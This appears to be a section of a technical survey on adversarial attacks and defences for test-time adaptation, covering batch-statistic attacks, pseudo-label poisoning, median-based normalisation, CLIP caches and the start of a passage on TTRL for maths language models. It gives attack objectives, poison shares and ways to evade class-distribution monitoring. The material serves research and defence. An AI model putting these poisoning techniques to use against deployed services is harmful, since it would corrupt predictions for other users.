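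The method worked much less well with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested a variant of Rejectron that needs no training labels. It caught the images produced by one standard attack but missed those from another, which looked very similar to ordinary photographs and caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a harmless set that was only a little brighter. The theory doesn't rule out either failure, because a deep network's VC dimension, d, is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. With 10,000 examples, ε already exceeds 100% when d is 1,000.

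### Networks that adapt to an attack

Other defences always give an answer, but first adapt the network to the inputs it has received. They aim to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The usual protection is adversarial training, which trains the network on such inputs from the start. This helps, but the attacker can still study the finished network and look for inputs that fool it. A network that changes after the attacker has committed to an input seems harder to fool.

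RMC (runtime masking and cleansing), from 2020, stores adversarial training examples. When an input arrives, RMC retrains the network on the nearest stored examples, then classifies the input. DENT (defensive entropy minimization), which several of Tent's developers proposed in 2021, uses a version of Tent's update but restarts from the original network each time.

Both seemed to work very well, but many of the tests used inputs designed to fool the original, frozen network. On the line, suppose an attacker can move A's inputs from 3 by up to 4 units. With the boundary frozen at 5, moving them to 5.5 is enough to get them mislabelled. If the defence responds by moving the boundary to 6, it labels them correctly, and this counts as a success in the test. But an attacker who had tried out the update beforehand could have moved the inputs to 7.

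The attacker can't simply aim at the updated boundary, because inputs at 7 may move it somewhere else. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

maximise L(Γ(U), U) over all permitted batches U

where U is the altered batch, Γ(U) is the model that the defence produces from it, and L is that model's loss on the batch. Any change to U also changes the model that U has to fool.

Their attack starts with a batch that fools the original model and runs the defence on it to get an updated model. It then looks for a batch that fools both models, runs the defence on that batch to get another model, and repeats the process against all the models collected so far. Finally, it keeps the batch that did the most damage to the model updated on it. Because this batch fools many similar models, it is likely to fool the defender's too, even though the attacker can't know the random choices the defender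 will make.

The table shows accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images, where the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The second column gives accuracy for a frozen network without the defence. The third gives accuracy when the attack targeted a frozen network and the defence then adapted. The last gives the lowest accuracy under any attack Chen and colleagues tried.

| Defence | No defence | Attack on a frozen network | Strongest attack |
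|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, adversarially trained network | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| Matching test features to training features | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial training from scratch for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC was worse than no defence when used with an adversarially trained network. DENT's developers had reported gains of more than 20 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues found changes of between −0.6 and +2.4 points across seven networks. They used only 1,000 images, so a difference of one point is ten images.

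An attack that targeted the frozen network, without simulating DENT's updates, lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 59.5% by trying to make the network confidently wrong. This makes sense because minimising entropy strengthens whatever the network already predicts. The update may correct an input pushed just over the decision boundary, but not one pushed further. DENT also failed completely when the attacker could collect many inputs and choose which ones would arrive together in a batch.

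Only the defence in the last row kept a substantial gain. It trains a new network after the attacker has chosen the inputs, using random choices that the attacker can't know. The attacker prepared for it by attacking ten networks trained in the same way. The benefit seems to come mainly from hiding the final network rather than from learning from the test inputs. The defence also takes a great deal of computation, since each batch requires a full round of adversarial training.

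In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) report that Croce, Gowal and colleagues also found only small gains in robustness when they evaluated adaptive defences in 2022. A high score against an attack on a frozen model may therefore only mean that the attack was not designed for a model that adapts.

### Changing other people's predictions

In all these tests, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify the altered inputs. Wu and colleagues considered an attacker who leaves the target input unchanged and alters others in the same batch, which they called the Distribution Invading Attack. It exploits methods such as Tent, in which the batch statistics make each prediction depend on every input in the batch.

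Let X be the batch, made up of malicious inputs X_mal and benign inputs X_ben. The attacker picks a benign input x and a wrong label y for it, and solves

minimise ℓ(f(x; θ(X)), y) over X_mal

where f is the model and ℓ is small when it gives x the label y. The parameters θ(X) consist of three parts:

- the normalisation statistics, μ(X) and σ²(X)
- the parameters that the method trains, such as Tent's scales and shifts, at the values that minimise the method's own loss on X
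- all the other parameters, which stay fixed.

The problem has two levels because the attacker's minimisation contains the model's. To solve it, Wu and colleagues repeatedly adjust the malicious images to make the wrong label more likely. They usually ignore the parameter training because it is only one small step per batch. Including it made the attack about ten times slower and typically changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. The attack therefore works mainly through the batch statistics, and the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator uses.

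The two-class example shows how a few inputs can do this. After the +6 shift, a balanced batch has a mean of 11, and the model puts its boundary there. Suppose one of A's inputs is at 10.8, just on the correct side. The attacker replaces ten of the 200 inputs in the batch with inputs at 0. This lowers the mean, and therefore the boundary, from about 11 to about 10.5, so the model labels the input at 10.8 as B even though nobody has altered it.

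Flipping all of A's inputs requires more extreme values. Ten inputs at −100 would lower the mean to 5.45, below A's inputs at 6, and raise the standard deviation from 5 to about 25. Normalisation would then put A's inputs at 0.02 instead of −1, and B's at 0.43 instead of 1. In a real network, an image's pixel values have fixed limits, but small changes to the statistics add up over dozens of layers.

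Wu and colleagues tested the attack on six adaptation methods, using batches of 200 images and corruptions of medium severity. In each batch they chose a target image and a wrong label at random, and counted the attack as a success if the model gave the target that label. The ranges cover the six methods.

| Malicious images per batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | – | – | 58–81% |
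| 10 (5%) | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 20 (10%) | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 83–93% | nearly 100% | – |

With 5% malicious images, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against every method on ImageNet-C, but only about 25% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C images are much larger, which gives the attacker more pixels to adjust. The model is also less accurate on them, and uncertain predictions are easier to change. Within ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded least often on brightened images, which the model classifies most accurately.

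The attacker can also aim to cause as many errors as possible. When 10% of the images were malicious, the error on untouched ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% for a model that replaced only its normalisation statistics. A variant designed to avoid notice penalises errors on all images except the target. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, it still succeeded more than 75% of the time, and accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points.

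The attack works even when the changes to the malicious images are almost invisible. With each colour value changed by at most 8 out of 255, 32 malicious images per batch gave nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C. ETA's entropy filter does not stop the attack, because it only selects which inputs are used to train the parameters, and by then all of the inputs have affected the batch statistics.

These results assume a powerful attacker who knows the model's parameters just before the batch arrives, can read all the benign inputs in it, and can place malicious inputs in the same batch. To cause general errors, the attacker also needs the correct labels of the benign inputs. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of someone with this access. An outside attacker who can't see the benign inputs might use similar images from the internet instead, but Wu and colleagues leave this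 to future work.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) relaxed one of the assumptions by testing a grey-box attacker who knew only the starting parameters, while the model continued to adapt. Against Tent on CIFAR-10-C, with 20% malicious images, the attack's success rate fell from 72.4% to 53.7%. Knowing the current parameters clearly helps, but the attack remains dangerous without them. The attacker could apparently still see the other inputs, which may be harder to arrange than access to the current parameters.

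The model computes new statistics for every batch, so damage done through them lasts only for that batch. If the method also trains the model's parameters, some of the damage can persist.

### Protecting the batch statistics

One possible protection is to start from an adversarially trained network. With eight malicious images per batch, this cut the attack's success on ImageNet-C by about 80%, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the trained network's parameters, so the test assumed an attacker who knew about the defence.

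Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a standard network scored 94.8%, while three adversarially trained networks of the same design scored 87% to 88%. Adaptation raised their scores to between 88% and 93%. On corrupted ImageNet images, adversarially trained networks were about ten points less accurate than a standard one before adaptation and about equal to it afterwards. On CIFAR-100-C, they remained less accurate even after adaptation. An operator who has only a finished model also can't easily add adversarial training.

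Another protection is to mix the batch statistics with the training statistics, which the attacker can't change. Schneider and colleagues had already done this for small batches, and Wu and colleagues varied the weight τ of the training statistics. With τ = 0.6, an attacker who moves the batch mean by 0.5 moves the boundary by only 0.2. But the model also adapts less. On the line, the boundary after a sudden shift s is at 5 + 0.4s, so A's inputs stay on the right side only if s is below about 8.3. There is no such limit when the model uses the batch mean alone.

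On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6. With τ at 0.6, attacks using 20 malicious images per batch succeeded against adversarially trained networks about 20% of the time. The attack changes the statistics most in the last layers, so Wu and colleagues also tried using only training statistics in those layers, which lowered accuracy by up to about two points. With both measures, the attack's success rate against a standard network fell from 100% to about 50%.

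Park and colleagues later tested the two measures together on a standard network, using an attacker who knew about them. Success was 32.2% on ImageNet-C with 10% malicious images, and 33.9% on CIFAR-10-C with 20%. They then proposed MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with the median:

η = median of x, and ρ² = mean of (x − η)²

The layer then normalises with η and ρ² in place of the usual mean and variance. The values 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, for example, have a mean and median of 11. If an attacker changes the 13 to −100, the mean falls to −11.6 but the median falls only to 10. Park and colleagues proved that a single malicious value can move the mean arbitrarily far, while the median stays within the range of the benign values if fewer than half of the values are malicious.

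That range can be wide, though. If half of the inputs are at 6 and half at 16, the median is usually taken as 11, halfway between them. Ten malicious inputs below 6 in a batch of 200 would move the median to 6, where A's inputs lie. The median is more stable when most values cluster around the middle. The theorem also doesn't cover ρ², which is still a mean, so an extreme input can inflate it.

To protect the variance as well, Park and colleagues tried replacing ρ with the median distance from η. The table compares these options for a model that replaces only its normalisation statistics, at the highest corruption severity. The attacker controlled 20% of each batch for the two CIFAR datasets and 10% for ImageNet-C.

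| Statistics | Measure | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Attack success | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| | Error without attack | 14.9% | 40.1% | 66.6% |
| MedBN | Attack success | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| | Error without attack | 15.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% |
| Median for both | Attack success | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| | Error without attack | 18.4% | 46.1% | 85.1% |

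MedBN blocked nearly all targeted attacks on ImageNet-C, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points there and by less than a point on the CIFAR datasets. Park and colleagues recommend MedBN over using medians for both statistics, which made the model much less accurate on ImageNet-C.

MedBN was less effective against attacks meant to cause general errors. On CIFAR-10-C, such an attack raised the error to 31.0% with ordinary batch statistics and to 22.3% with MedBN, about seven points above the error without an attack. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C also became more successful as the attacker's share of the batch grew, with a success rate of 38.3% when 40% of the batch was malicious.

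The attacker in these tests knew about MedBN and used the median when preparing the malicious images. Park and colleagues also designed an attack to get around MedBN by keeping the median of the malicious inputs close to that of the benign ones. Against Tent with MedBN, this attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the plain attack. But it also succeeded less often against Tent with ordinary statistics, at 31.9% compared with 72.4%. The extra requirement evidently weakened the attack, so this result is little evidence that MedBN would withstand a better-designed one.

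Methods that adapt to each input separately, such as MEMO, are immune to this attack, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse than those that use a batch.

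## Poisoned pseudo-labels in adapting networks, 2023 to 2026

The Distribution Invading Attack's effect on batch statistics ends with the hostile batch, but damage persists in anything the model keeps, such as its trained parameters or a running average of its statistics. One user's inputs can then cause errors for people who use the model much later.

An attacker can poison an adapting model with inputs that it classifies with low confidence, because these cause large updates, often in the wrong direction. An attacker can also use inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence, which pass the entropy filters in methods such as EATA and train the model to predict the wrong class.

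### How one input misleads an update

In the two-class example used earlier to explain collapse, minimising entropy pushes the boundary away from each input. The formula given there puts the strength of this push at 0.033 for an ordinary input at 0 or 10, which is 5 units from the boundary. The push is nearly seven times as strong for an input 1.5 units away, which the model labels with 82% confidence.

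Ordinary A and B inputs push the boundary in opposite directions and cancel out. Suppose an attacker keeps sending inputs 1.5 units above the boundary, wherever it is. These push the boundary towards A, and A's inputs push back harder as the model's confidence in them falls. If 10% of the traffic is hostile, the boundary settles at about 4.1 and no ordinary input changes its label. If more than about a third is hostile, A's inputs can't stop the boundary from passing 0, and the model labels everything B. This model therefore has a tipping point, unlike a poisoned anomaly detector, whose centre moved gradually further as the attacker's share grew.

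A filter that rejects inputs the model is uncertain about would stop this attack, so the attacker needs inputs that the model mislabels with confidence. When inputs are points on a line, one far above the boundary looks like B, and training on it as B does not mislead the model. Real inputs have many features, so the model can confidently label an altered image of A as B even though the image keeps most of what makes it an A.

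Suppose instead that each input has two features. Ordinary A inputs are at (−1, 0) and B inputs at (1, 0). The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 2, and labels an input B if its score is positive. Ordinary inputs score −2 or 2, so the model labels them correctly with 88% confidence. The attacker changes an A input's features to (−1, 3). It now scores 4, and the model labels it B with 98% confidence.

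Minimising entropy raises this score further. One update with a step size of 1 increases w₂ but lowers w₁ from 2 to 1.93, because the first feature was evidence against B. If the attacker adjusts each new input to keep the model's confidence at 98%, w₁ reaches zero after about 28 inputs, and the model can no longer distinguish ordinary A inputs from ordinary B inputs.

Without a filter, ordinary inputs would prevent this, since each one raises w₁ by 0.21, three times as much as a hostile input lowers it. But a filter that requires 95% confidence rejects the ordinary inputs and admits only the hostile ones. Although this is an extreme case, a shift often makes a model less confident about ordinary inputs, and the attacker can then supply a larger share of the updates than of the traffic.

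### Attacking four methods from outside

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) assumes an attacker who knows which adaptation method the operator uses, but not the network's design, weights or outputs. The attacker therefore prepares images on a different network, trained on a similar kind of data, and hopes they will have the same effect on the operator's network.

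They attacked four methods:

- Against test-time training, the attacker alters images so that the network misjudges their rotation. The true angle is still the training label, so the label is correct, but learning to recognise it in these images damages the features that the classifier relies on.
- DUA keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics and moves it towards the statistics of each new image. Adding random noise to an image is enough to distort the average, and the attacker needs no network to prepare it.
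- Tent minimises entropy, so the attacker makes images that a network finds as uncertain as possible.
- RPL, which uses the robust pseudo-label loss of Rusak and colleagues, receives the same images as Tent.

In a network adapting with DUA, ten noisy images cut accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 76.20% to 41.83%. DUA's step size starts at about 10% and shrinks towards 0.5%, so the first ten inputs after deployment make up more than half of the running average.

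Tent was much harder to damage. It lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 15.2 on low-contrast ones, but only after 8,000 poisoned images in 40 batches of 200. RPL lost 7.7 and 10.1 points. Test-time training was closer to DUA in how easily it was damaged. After 50 poisoned images, its accuracy on blurred images was 30.87%, compared with 61.90% for the frozen network.

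In these tests the model received only poisoned images. Cong and colleagues also ran tests that mixed poisoned images with ordinary ones. When each of Tent's inputs had a 20% chance of being poisoned, its accuracy fell by 2.9 points on unaltered images and by 11.6 points on low-contrast ones. When the chance was 50%, the accuracy of test-time training fell by 4.9 points on unaltered images.

Unpoisoned inputs gave little protection when they came before an attack, but helped much more when they came after it. Test-time training gained 8.5 points on blurred images from 5,000 unpoisoned inputs, then lost 22.6 points after 100 poisoned ones. When DUA received 500 poisoned images followed by 500 unpoisoned ones, its accuracy on blurred images recovered to 66.17%. In the opposite order, it ended at 44.43%, below the frozen network's 58.10%.

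DUA's running average explains the difference. At a step size of 0.5%, 500 inputs replace about 92% of the average, so it depends mostly on recent inputs. The damage remains after the attacker's inputs stop, but it fades if enough ordinary inputs follow. An attacker who keeps sending inputs can prevent that recovery.

### An attacker who is just another user

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies overstated the danger by assuming attackers could do too much. Their own attacker can't see the model's current weights or other users' inputs, and can't send all the poison before adaptation begins. They classify the attack by Cong and colleagues as one that happens before adaptation, although Cong and colleagues had also tested mixing poison into a live stream.

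Their attacker knows the network's design and starting weights, which is realistic if the operator uses a public model. The service also returns its predicted probabilities for the attacker's own images. The attacker uses these to keep a private copy of the model roughly up to date and prepares new poison on that copy.

In the low-entropy attack on EATA, described below, the error was 23.28% when the attacker used only the starting weights, 45.20% with the updated copy, and 52.32% with the real current weights. Hiding the current weights therefore gives limited protection if the service reveals its probabilities.

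The poison also has to affect images that the attacker has never seen. Strongly altered images often produce features unlike those of any ordinary image, so training on them may have little effect on how the model treats ordinary inputs. Su and colleagues therefore require a poisoned image's features in the network's intermediate layers to resemble those of the unaltered version. Without this requirement, the low-entropy attack raised EATA's error only to 20.16%.

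They designed two attacks:

- The high-entropy attack aims for predictions that give the correct class no probability and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. The model is then both uncertain and wrong. An attack that only maximises uncertainty may leave the correct class in the lead, in which case the update could even help. When the attacker used only the starting weights and did not constrain the features, maximising uncertainty raised Tent's error to 33.78%, while the high-entropy attack raised it to 63.00%.
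- The low-entropy attack makes the model confident in a wrong class. It pairs each true class with a different wrong one, so that the wrong labels are spread over all the classes. Otherwise many would fall into one class, and methods such as EATA and ROID give less weight to inputs from classes that are already common.

Some operators watch for predictions concentrating on a few classes, and the adaptive resets of Lim and colleagues respond to this sign. The attack is designed to avoid that concentration by balancing the wrong labels across classes, which also makes the sign less reliable.

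In the main test, half of all inputs were poisoned, in batches placed between batches of ordinary images. Each ordinary batch supplied its own normalisation statistics, so the harm had to come from what the model had learned earlier. The table gives error rates on the ordinary images of CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption severity. Su and colleagues call this error rate the attack success rate, although it includes mistakes the model would make without an attack. A frozen model misclassified 43.81% of the images.

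| Method | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.72% | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 72.40% | 51.99% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 29.73% | 45.20% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 24.56% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.54% | 18.12% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 17.00% | 19.06% |

Tent and RPL, which train on every input, did far worse than the frozen model under both attacks. EATA's filter blocked much of the high-entropy attack, but EATA did slightly worse than the frozen model under the low-entropy attack. CoTTA and ROID hardly changed.

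Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work implied, based partly on results for CoTTA and ROID and partly on how poorly older attacks did under the new rules. The Distribution Invading Attack, modified to fit those rules, raised the average error over seven methods only from 18.28% to 20.05%. Chen and colleagues' attack on adaptive defences raised Tent's error to at most 38.80%, because it was designed to get the attacker's own images misclassified, not other people's.

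The conclusion is fair for methods with several safeguards, but it doesn't apply to Tent. Su and colleagues' own attacks did much more damage than the older attacks under the same rules, so the older attacks' weak results don't show that methods are safe.

On CIFAR-100-C, Tent had an error of 60.25% without any attack, worse than the frozen model's 46.23%. An older attack, designed to poison ordinary training, lowered Tent's error to 33.87%, presumably because its images interrupted a collapse that was already under way. The high-entropy attack instead raised Tent's error to 92.08%.

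### How much poison it takes

Half of the traffic is a lot for one attacker to supply, especially on a busy service. Su and colleagues repeated some of the CIFAR-10-C tests with fewer poisoned inputs. The table shows the results of the more damaging attack for each method.

| Share of inputs poisoned | Tent, high-entropy attack | EATA, low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.20% | 22.20% |
| 20% | 62.19% | 28.29% |
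| 50% | 73.86% | 45.20% |

When 10% of the inputs were poisoned, the attack nearly doubled Tent's error, but Tent still made fewer mistakes than a frozen model. At 20%, Tent made many more mistakes than the frozen model. EATA became worse than the frozen model only when half of the inputs were poisoned.

The timing of the poison mattered less than the amount. When the attacker sent it all within a short period, Tent's error under the high-entropy attack was 74.93%, about the same as before. EATA's error under the low-entropy attack rose from 45.20% to 50.97%, and CoTTA's under the high-entropy attack rose from 17.54% to 20.86%.

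Whether a poisoned model is worse than a frozen one also depends on how poorly the frozen one performs under the shift. On ImageNet-C, the frozen model had an error of 82.08%. Poisoning half of the inputs raised Tent's error from 63.49% to 78.03%, so adapting still helped slightly. Benign batches still benefited from statistics computed from their own inputs, which help a lot on ImageNet-C.

The attacker in these tests could also change images by up to 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is about 77 of the 255 steps in a colour value, compared with 8 in many tests of adversarial examples. Su and colleagues point out that heavy corruption helps to hide the changes. Their rules are still no stricter than earlier ones about how much an image may change, though they are stricter about what the attacker knows.

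### Attacks without labels

The Distribution Invading Attack needs the correct labels to cause general errors, and nobody has these in a deployed system. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* that the attack became almost useless when it used the model's own guesses instead. On CIFAR-10-C, with 20% of each batch poisoned, it raised Tent's error from 19.72% to 33.62% with correct labels but only to 20.67% with guesses.

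Their alternative is to measure harm in feature space. In a well-trained network, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, as Papyan and colleagues had described. The attacker therefore looks for poison that moves benign features away from the average of their predicted class, draws the classes towards one another, and makes features change as much as possible during the update. The attacker needs no correct labels for any of these aims. The attack raised Tent's error to 37.95%, higher than the attack that used true labels. Most of the effect came from the last aim, which raised the error to 33.11% by itself.

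This attacker still needs a lot of access. In the main tests, it has the model's current weights and can see other users' inputs. When it had only the starting weights, Tent's error under attack fell to 35.98%, but it could still see the other users' inputs. Rifat and colleagues measured errors only within the attacked batch, so the results don't show how much damage would remain afterwards.

They criticise the attack by Cong and colleagues because it needs many consecutive poisoned batches, which frequent resets would interrupt. Resets do limit how long damage can last, but they would have to be much more frequent than RDumb's, which happen every 1,000 updates. Forty poisoned batches were enough to lower Tent's accuracy on foggy images by more than 12 points.

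### An attack that looks normal

An operator without labels can't see accuracy fall but can see the model assign an unusual number of inputs to one class. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack meant to avoid this sign. The attacker chooses a visual pattern, called a trigger, and aims to make the model give one chosen label to inputs that carry it, while predictions for all other inputs look the same as usual.

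The trigger could be a sticker on an object that someone else photographs. The attacker also has to place poisoned images in the same batch, where they alter the shared normalisation statistics so that the trigger works. Without those images, the adapting models gave the attacker's chosen label to about 3% of CIFAR-10-C inputs with the trigger.

In nearly every step of the attacker's preparation, a change that made the trigger work better also made other predictions look less normal. When Nguyen and Nguyen gave equal weight to making the trigger work and keeping other predictions normal, inputs with the trigger got the attacker's chosen label 37.65% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Giving priority to the trigger raised this to 91.03%. With that priority, the overall mix of predicted classes still stayed much closer to normal than under the attack by Rifat and colleagues.

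Predictions for other inputs can change even when the mix of predicted classes looks normal, for example if ten predictions switch from cat to dog and ten from dog to cat. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how often predictions for other inputs differed from those for altered copies of the same inputs. Their attack changed this measure by 21.14 on CIFAR-10-C, while adapted versions of Rifat and colleagues' attack and Su and colleagues' attack changed it by 28.06 and 18.08, respectively. An operator who monitored this kind of consistency might therefore notice a change.

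Nguyen and Nguyen poisoned half of the inputs by default, as Su and colleagues did in their tests. When the poisoned share varied between batches and was usually close to 10%, the success rate averaged about 38%. Nguyen and Nguyen didn't test whether the trigger still works in later batches without poison. Since the attack works through the statistics of one batch, it probably needs new poison in every batch it targets.

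The four studies give their attackers quite different powers, so their success rates aren't comparable.

| | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Rifat and colleagues | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the starting weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the current weights | No | No | Yes, except in one set of tests | No |
| Sees other users' inputs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest usual change to a colour value | 32 of 255 | 77 of 255 | 8 of 255 | 16 of 255 |
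| Usual share of poisoned inputs | Varies | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Measures damage after the hostile batch | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Researchers are also studying the threat in new settings. *FedPoisonTTP (2025)*, for example, examines federated personalisation, in which devices each adapt a shared model to their own users.

### Defending the update

Su and colleagues tested four safeguards by adding them to plain entropy minimisation. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10-C with half the inputs poisoned. The frozen model's error was 43.81%.

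| Safeguards | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| Confidence threshold | 35.86% | 46.24% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 20.05% | 24.01% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaged weights | 19.76% | 20.22% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.30% | 20.41% |
| Random restoration only | 50.68% | 29.68% |

The confidence threshold skips inputs whose entropy is above 5% of the maximum, so with ten classes it accepts only inputs that the model classifies with roughly 98% confidence or more. It blocked much of the high-entropy attack but did little against the low-entropy attack, which left the model slightly worse than a frozen model. Su and colleagues designed the low-entropy attack to get past such thresholds, so it is an adaptive attack on this safeguard. Poisoned inputs in the two later studies also tended to have low entropy.

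Augmentation, which requires the model to give similar predictions for an image and for randomly altered copies of it, helped against both attacks. Cropping or blurring can undo the effect of an attacker's changes to an image because those changes are precisely tuned. Adding augmentation to the threshold nearly halved the error under the low-entropy attack. But an attacker who expects this safeguard could prepare images that still work after cropping and blurring, which Su and colleagues didn't test.

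In methods that average weights, such as CoTTA, the labels come from a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the adapting model's. The averaging limits how much a short burst of poisoned inputs can change the labels, whether the predictions on those inputs are uncertain or confidently wrong. It gives less protection against an attacker who keeps up the poisoning. If an attacker pushed the adapting model to a bad state and held it there, the teacher would move only 10% of the way to that state after 100 updates, but 63% after 1,000.

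Random restoration gives each weight a 1% chance of returning to its original value at each update. If poisoned inputs move a weight by the same amount in the same direction at every update, its expected displacement levels off at about 99 times the step size. The same limit applies to adaptation on unpoisoned inputs. Used alone, random restoration reduced the damage from both attacks, though the model still performed worse than a frozen one under the high-entropy attack. It brought no further benefit when added to the other three safeguards.

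The table doesn't show how each combination performs without an attack, so it is unclear how much useful adaptation the safeguards prevent. Su and colleagues also added weight averaging when augmentation was already in place, so the small improvement from averaging may only mean that augmentation had left little damage to prevent.

Nguyen and Nguyen tried a simple adaptive attack on CoTTA, which combines augmentation, averaged weights and random restoration. CoTTA cut the success rate of their ordinary attack to about 13%. When they blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned images, the rate rose to about 41%. They had not optimised the attack against CoTTA, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

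They attribute CoTTA's protection to its averaged weights, which smooth out inconsistent updates. But their attack works mainly through the current batch's statistics, which weight averaging doesn't protect. The blurred and cropped poison may instead have overcome CoTTA's use of altered copies of each input. Either way, CoTTA's near-immunity in Su and colleagues' tests is not good evidence that it would resist an attack designed for it.

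Rifat and colleagues report that most existing defences barely work, including SAR, which Su and colleagues found fairly robust. The results are compatible. SAR's safeguards can reduce lasting damage from training, but they do not protect benign images that share normalisation statistics with poisoned ones, and Rifat and colleagues measured errors on those benign images.

Park and colleagues tested MedBN, their median-based protection for those statistics, against an attacker who also used medians. Rifat and colleagues found that poison prepared on a network with ordinary means still did substantial damage to one with MedBN. Nguyen and Nguyen used the same approach and obtained attack success rates of 72% to 84%. They suggest that medians make an attack harder to compute, because changing most values slightly doesn't move a median. An attacker who uses means to compute the attack avoids this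 problem.

Cong and colleagues tested four other defences on test-time training and judged none of them effective. Reducing the number of colour levels, randomly resizing and padding images, and JPEG compression all failed to stop the poison. Adversarial training stopped it, but lowered ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data about 13 times slower.

### Caches and prototypes

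There is little direct evidence about attacks on the caches and running prototypes of models such as CLIP. The closest evidence on the mechanism comes from experiments with self-updating face templates, in which the attacker corrupted stored features through ordinary use. For models like CLIP, the nearest work concerns stored examples with labels. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who knows everything about the data and the model and can change up to T stored examples or their labels. In an adapting cache, the model assigns the labels itself and the number of hostile entries can grow during use, so an operator can't simply assume that T is small.

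A cache such as TDA's keeps the features with the most confident predictions, which favours inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Suppose the text features for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and CLIP labels a photograph as a wolf with 99.3% confidence. The geometry allows another image feature to have a similarity of almost 0.99 to the photograph's and still get the label "dog" with equal confidence.

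If an attacker could make an image with that feature and get it into the cache for "dog", it would count as evidence that the wolf is a dog. With β = 5, its bonus would exceed that of three clean entries combined, each with a similarity of 0.7. Whether this changed the final label would depend on the weight the method gives the cache and on CLIP's initial confidence.

A running average such as PTA's can recover if the attack stops. After 100 clean, confidently classified inputs of the affected class, the attacker's inputs together have less than 1% of the weight.

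An attacker who wants to corrupt only one class needs little traffic. With 1,000 equally common classes, an attacker who supplies 1% of all inputs and gets them all assigned to one class accounts for 91% of that class's inputs. The model would have to receive about 100,000 inputs to get the 100 honest ones in that class that it needs to recover. An operator could limit how much each sender contributes to each class, but this works only if an attacker can't easily open many accounts.

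## Language models trained on their own majority answers

A language model that solves maths problems can supply its own pseudo-labels, even though it doesn't choose from a fixed set of classes. It picks each word partly at random, so an operator can ask it the same question many times, get different answers, and treat the most common one as correct. Researchers had already used this majority vote to choose a final answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used it to train the model.

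### Rewarding agreement

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. For each unlabelled question, TTRL works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
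4. An update makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. To save computation, it uses only 32 of the 64 solutions.

The size of the update depends on how each reward r compares with the others for the same question:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

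Zuo and colleagues tested the method on three sets of maths problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In each case they trained the model on the test questions, without their answers, and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. The table shows the accuracy of a single solution before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
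| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

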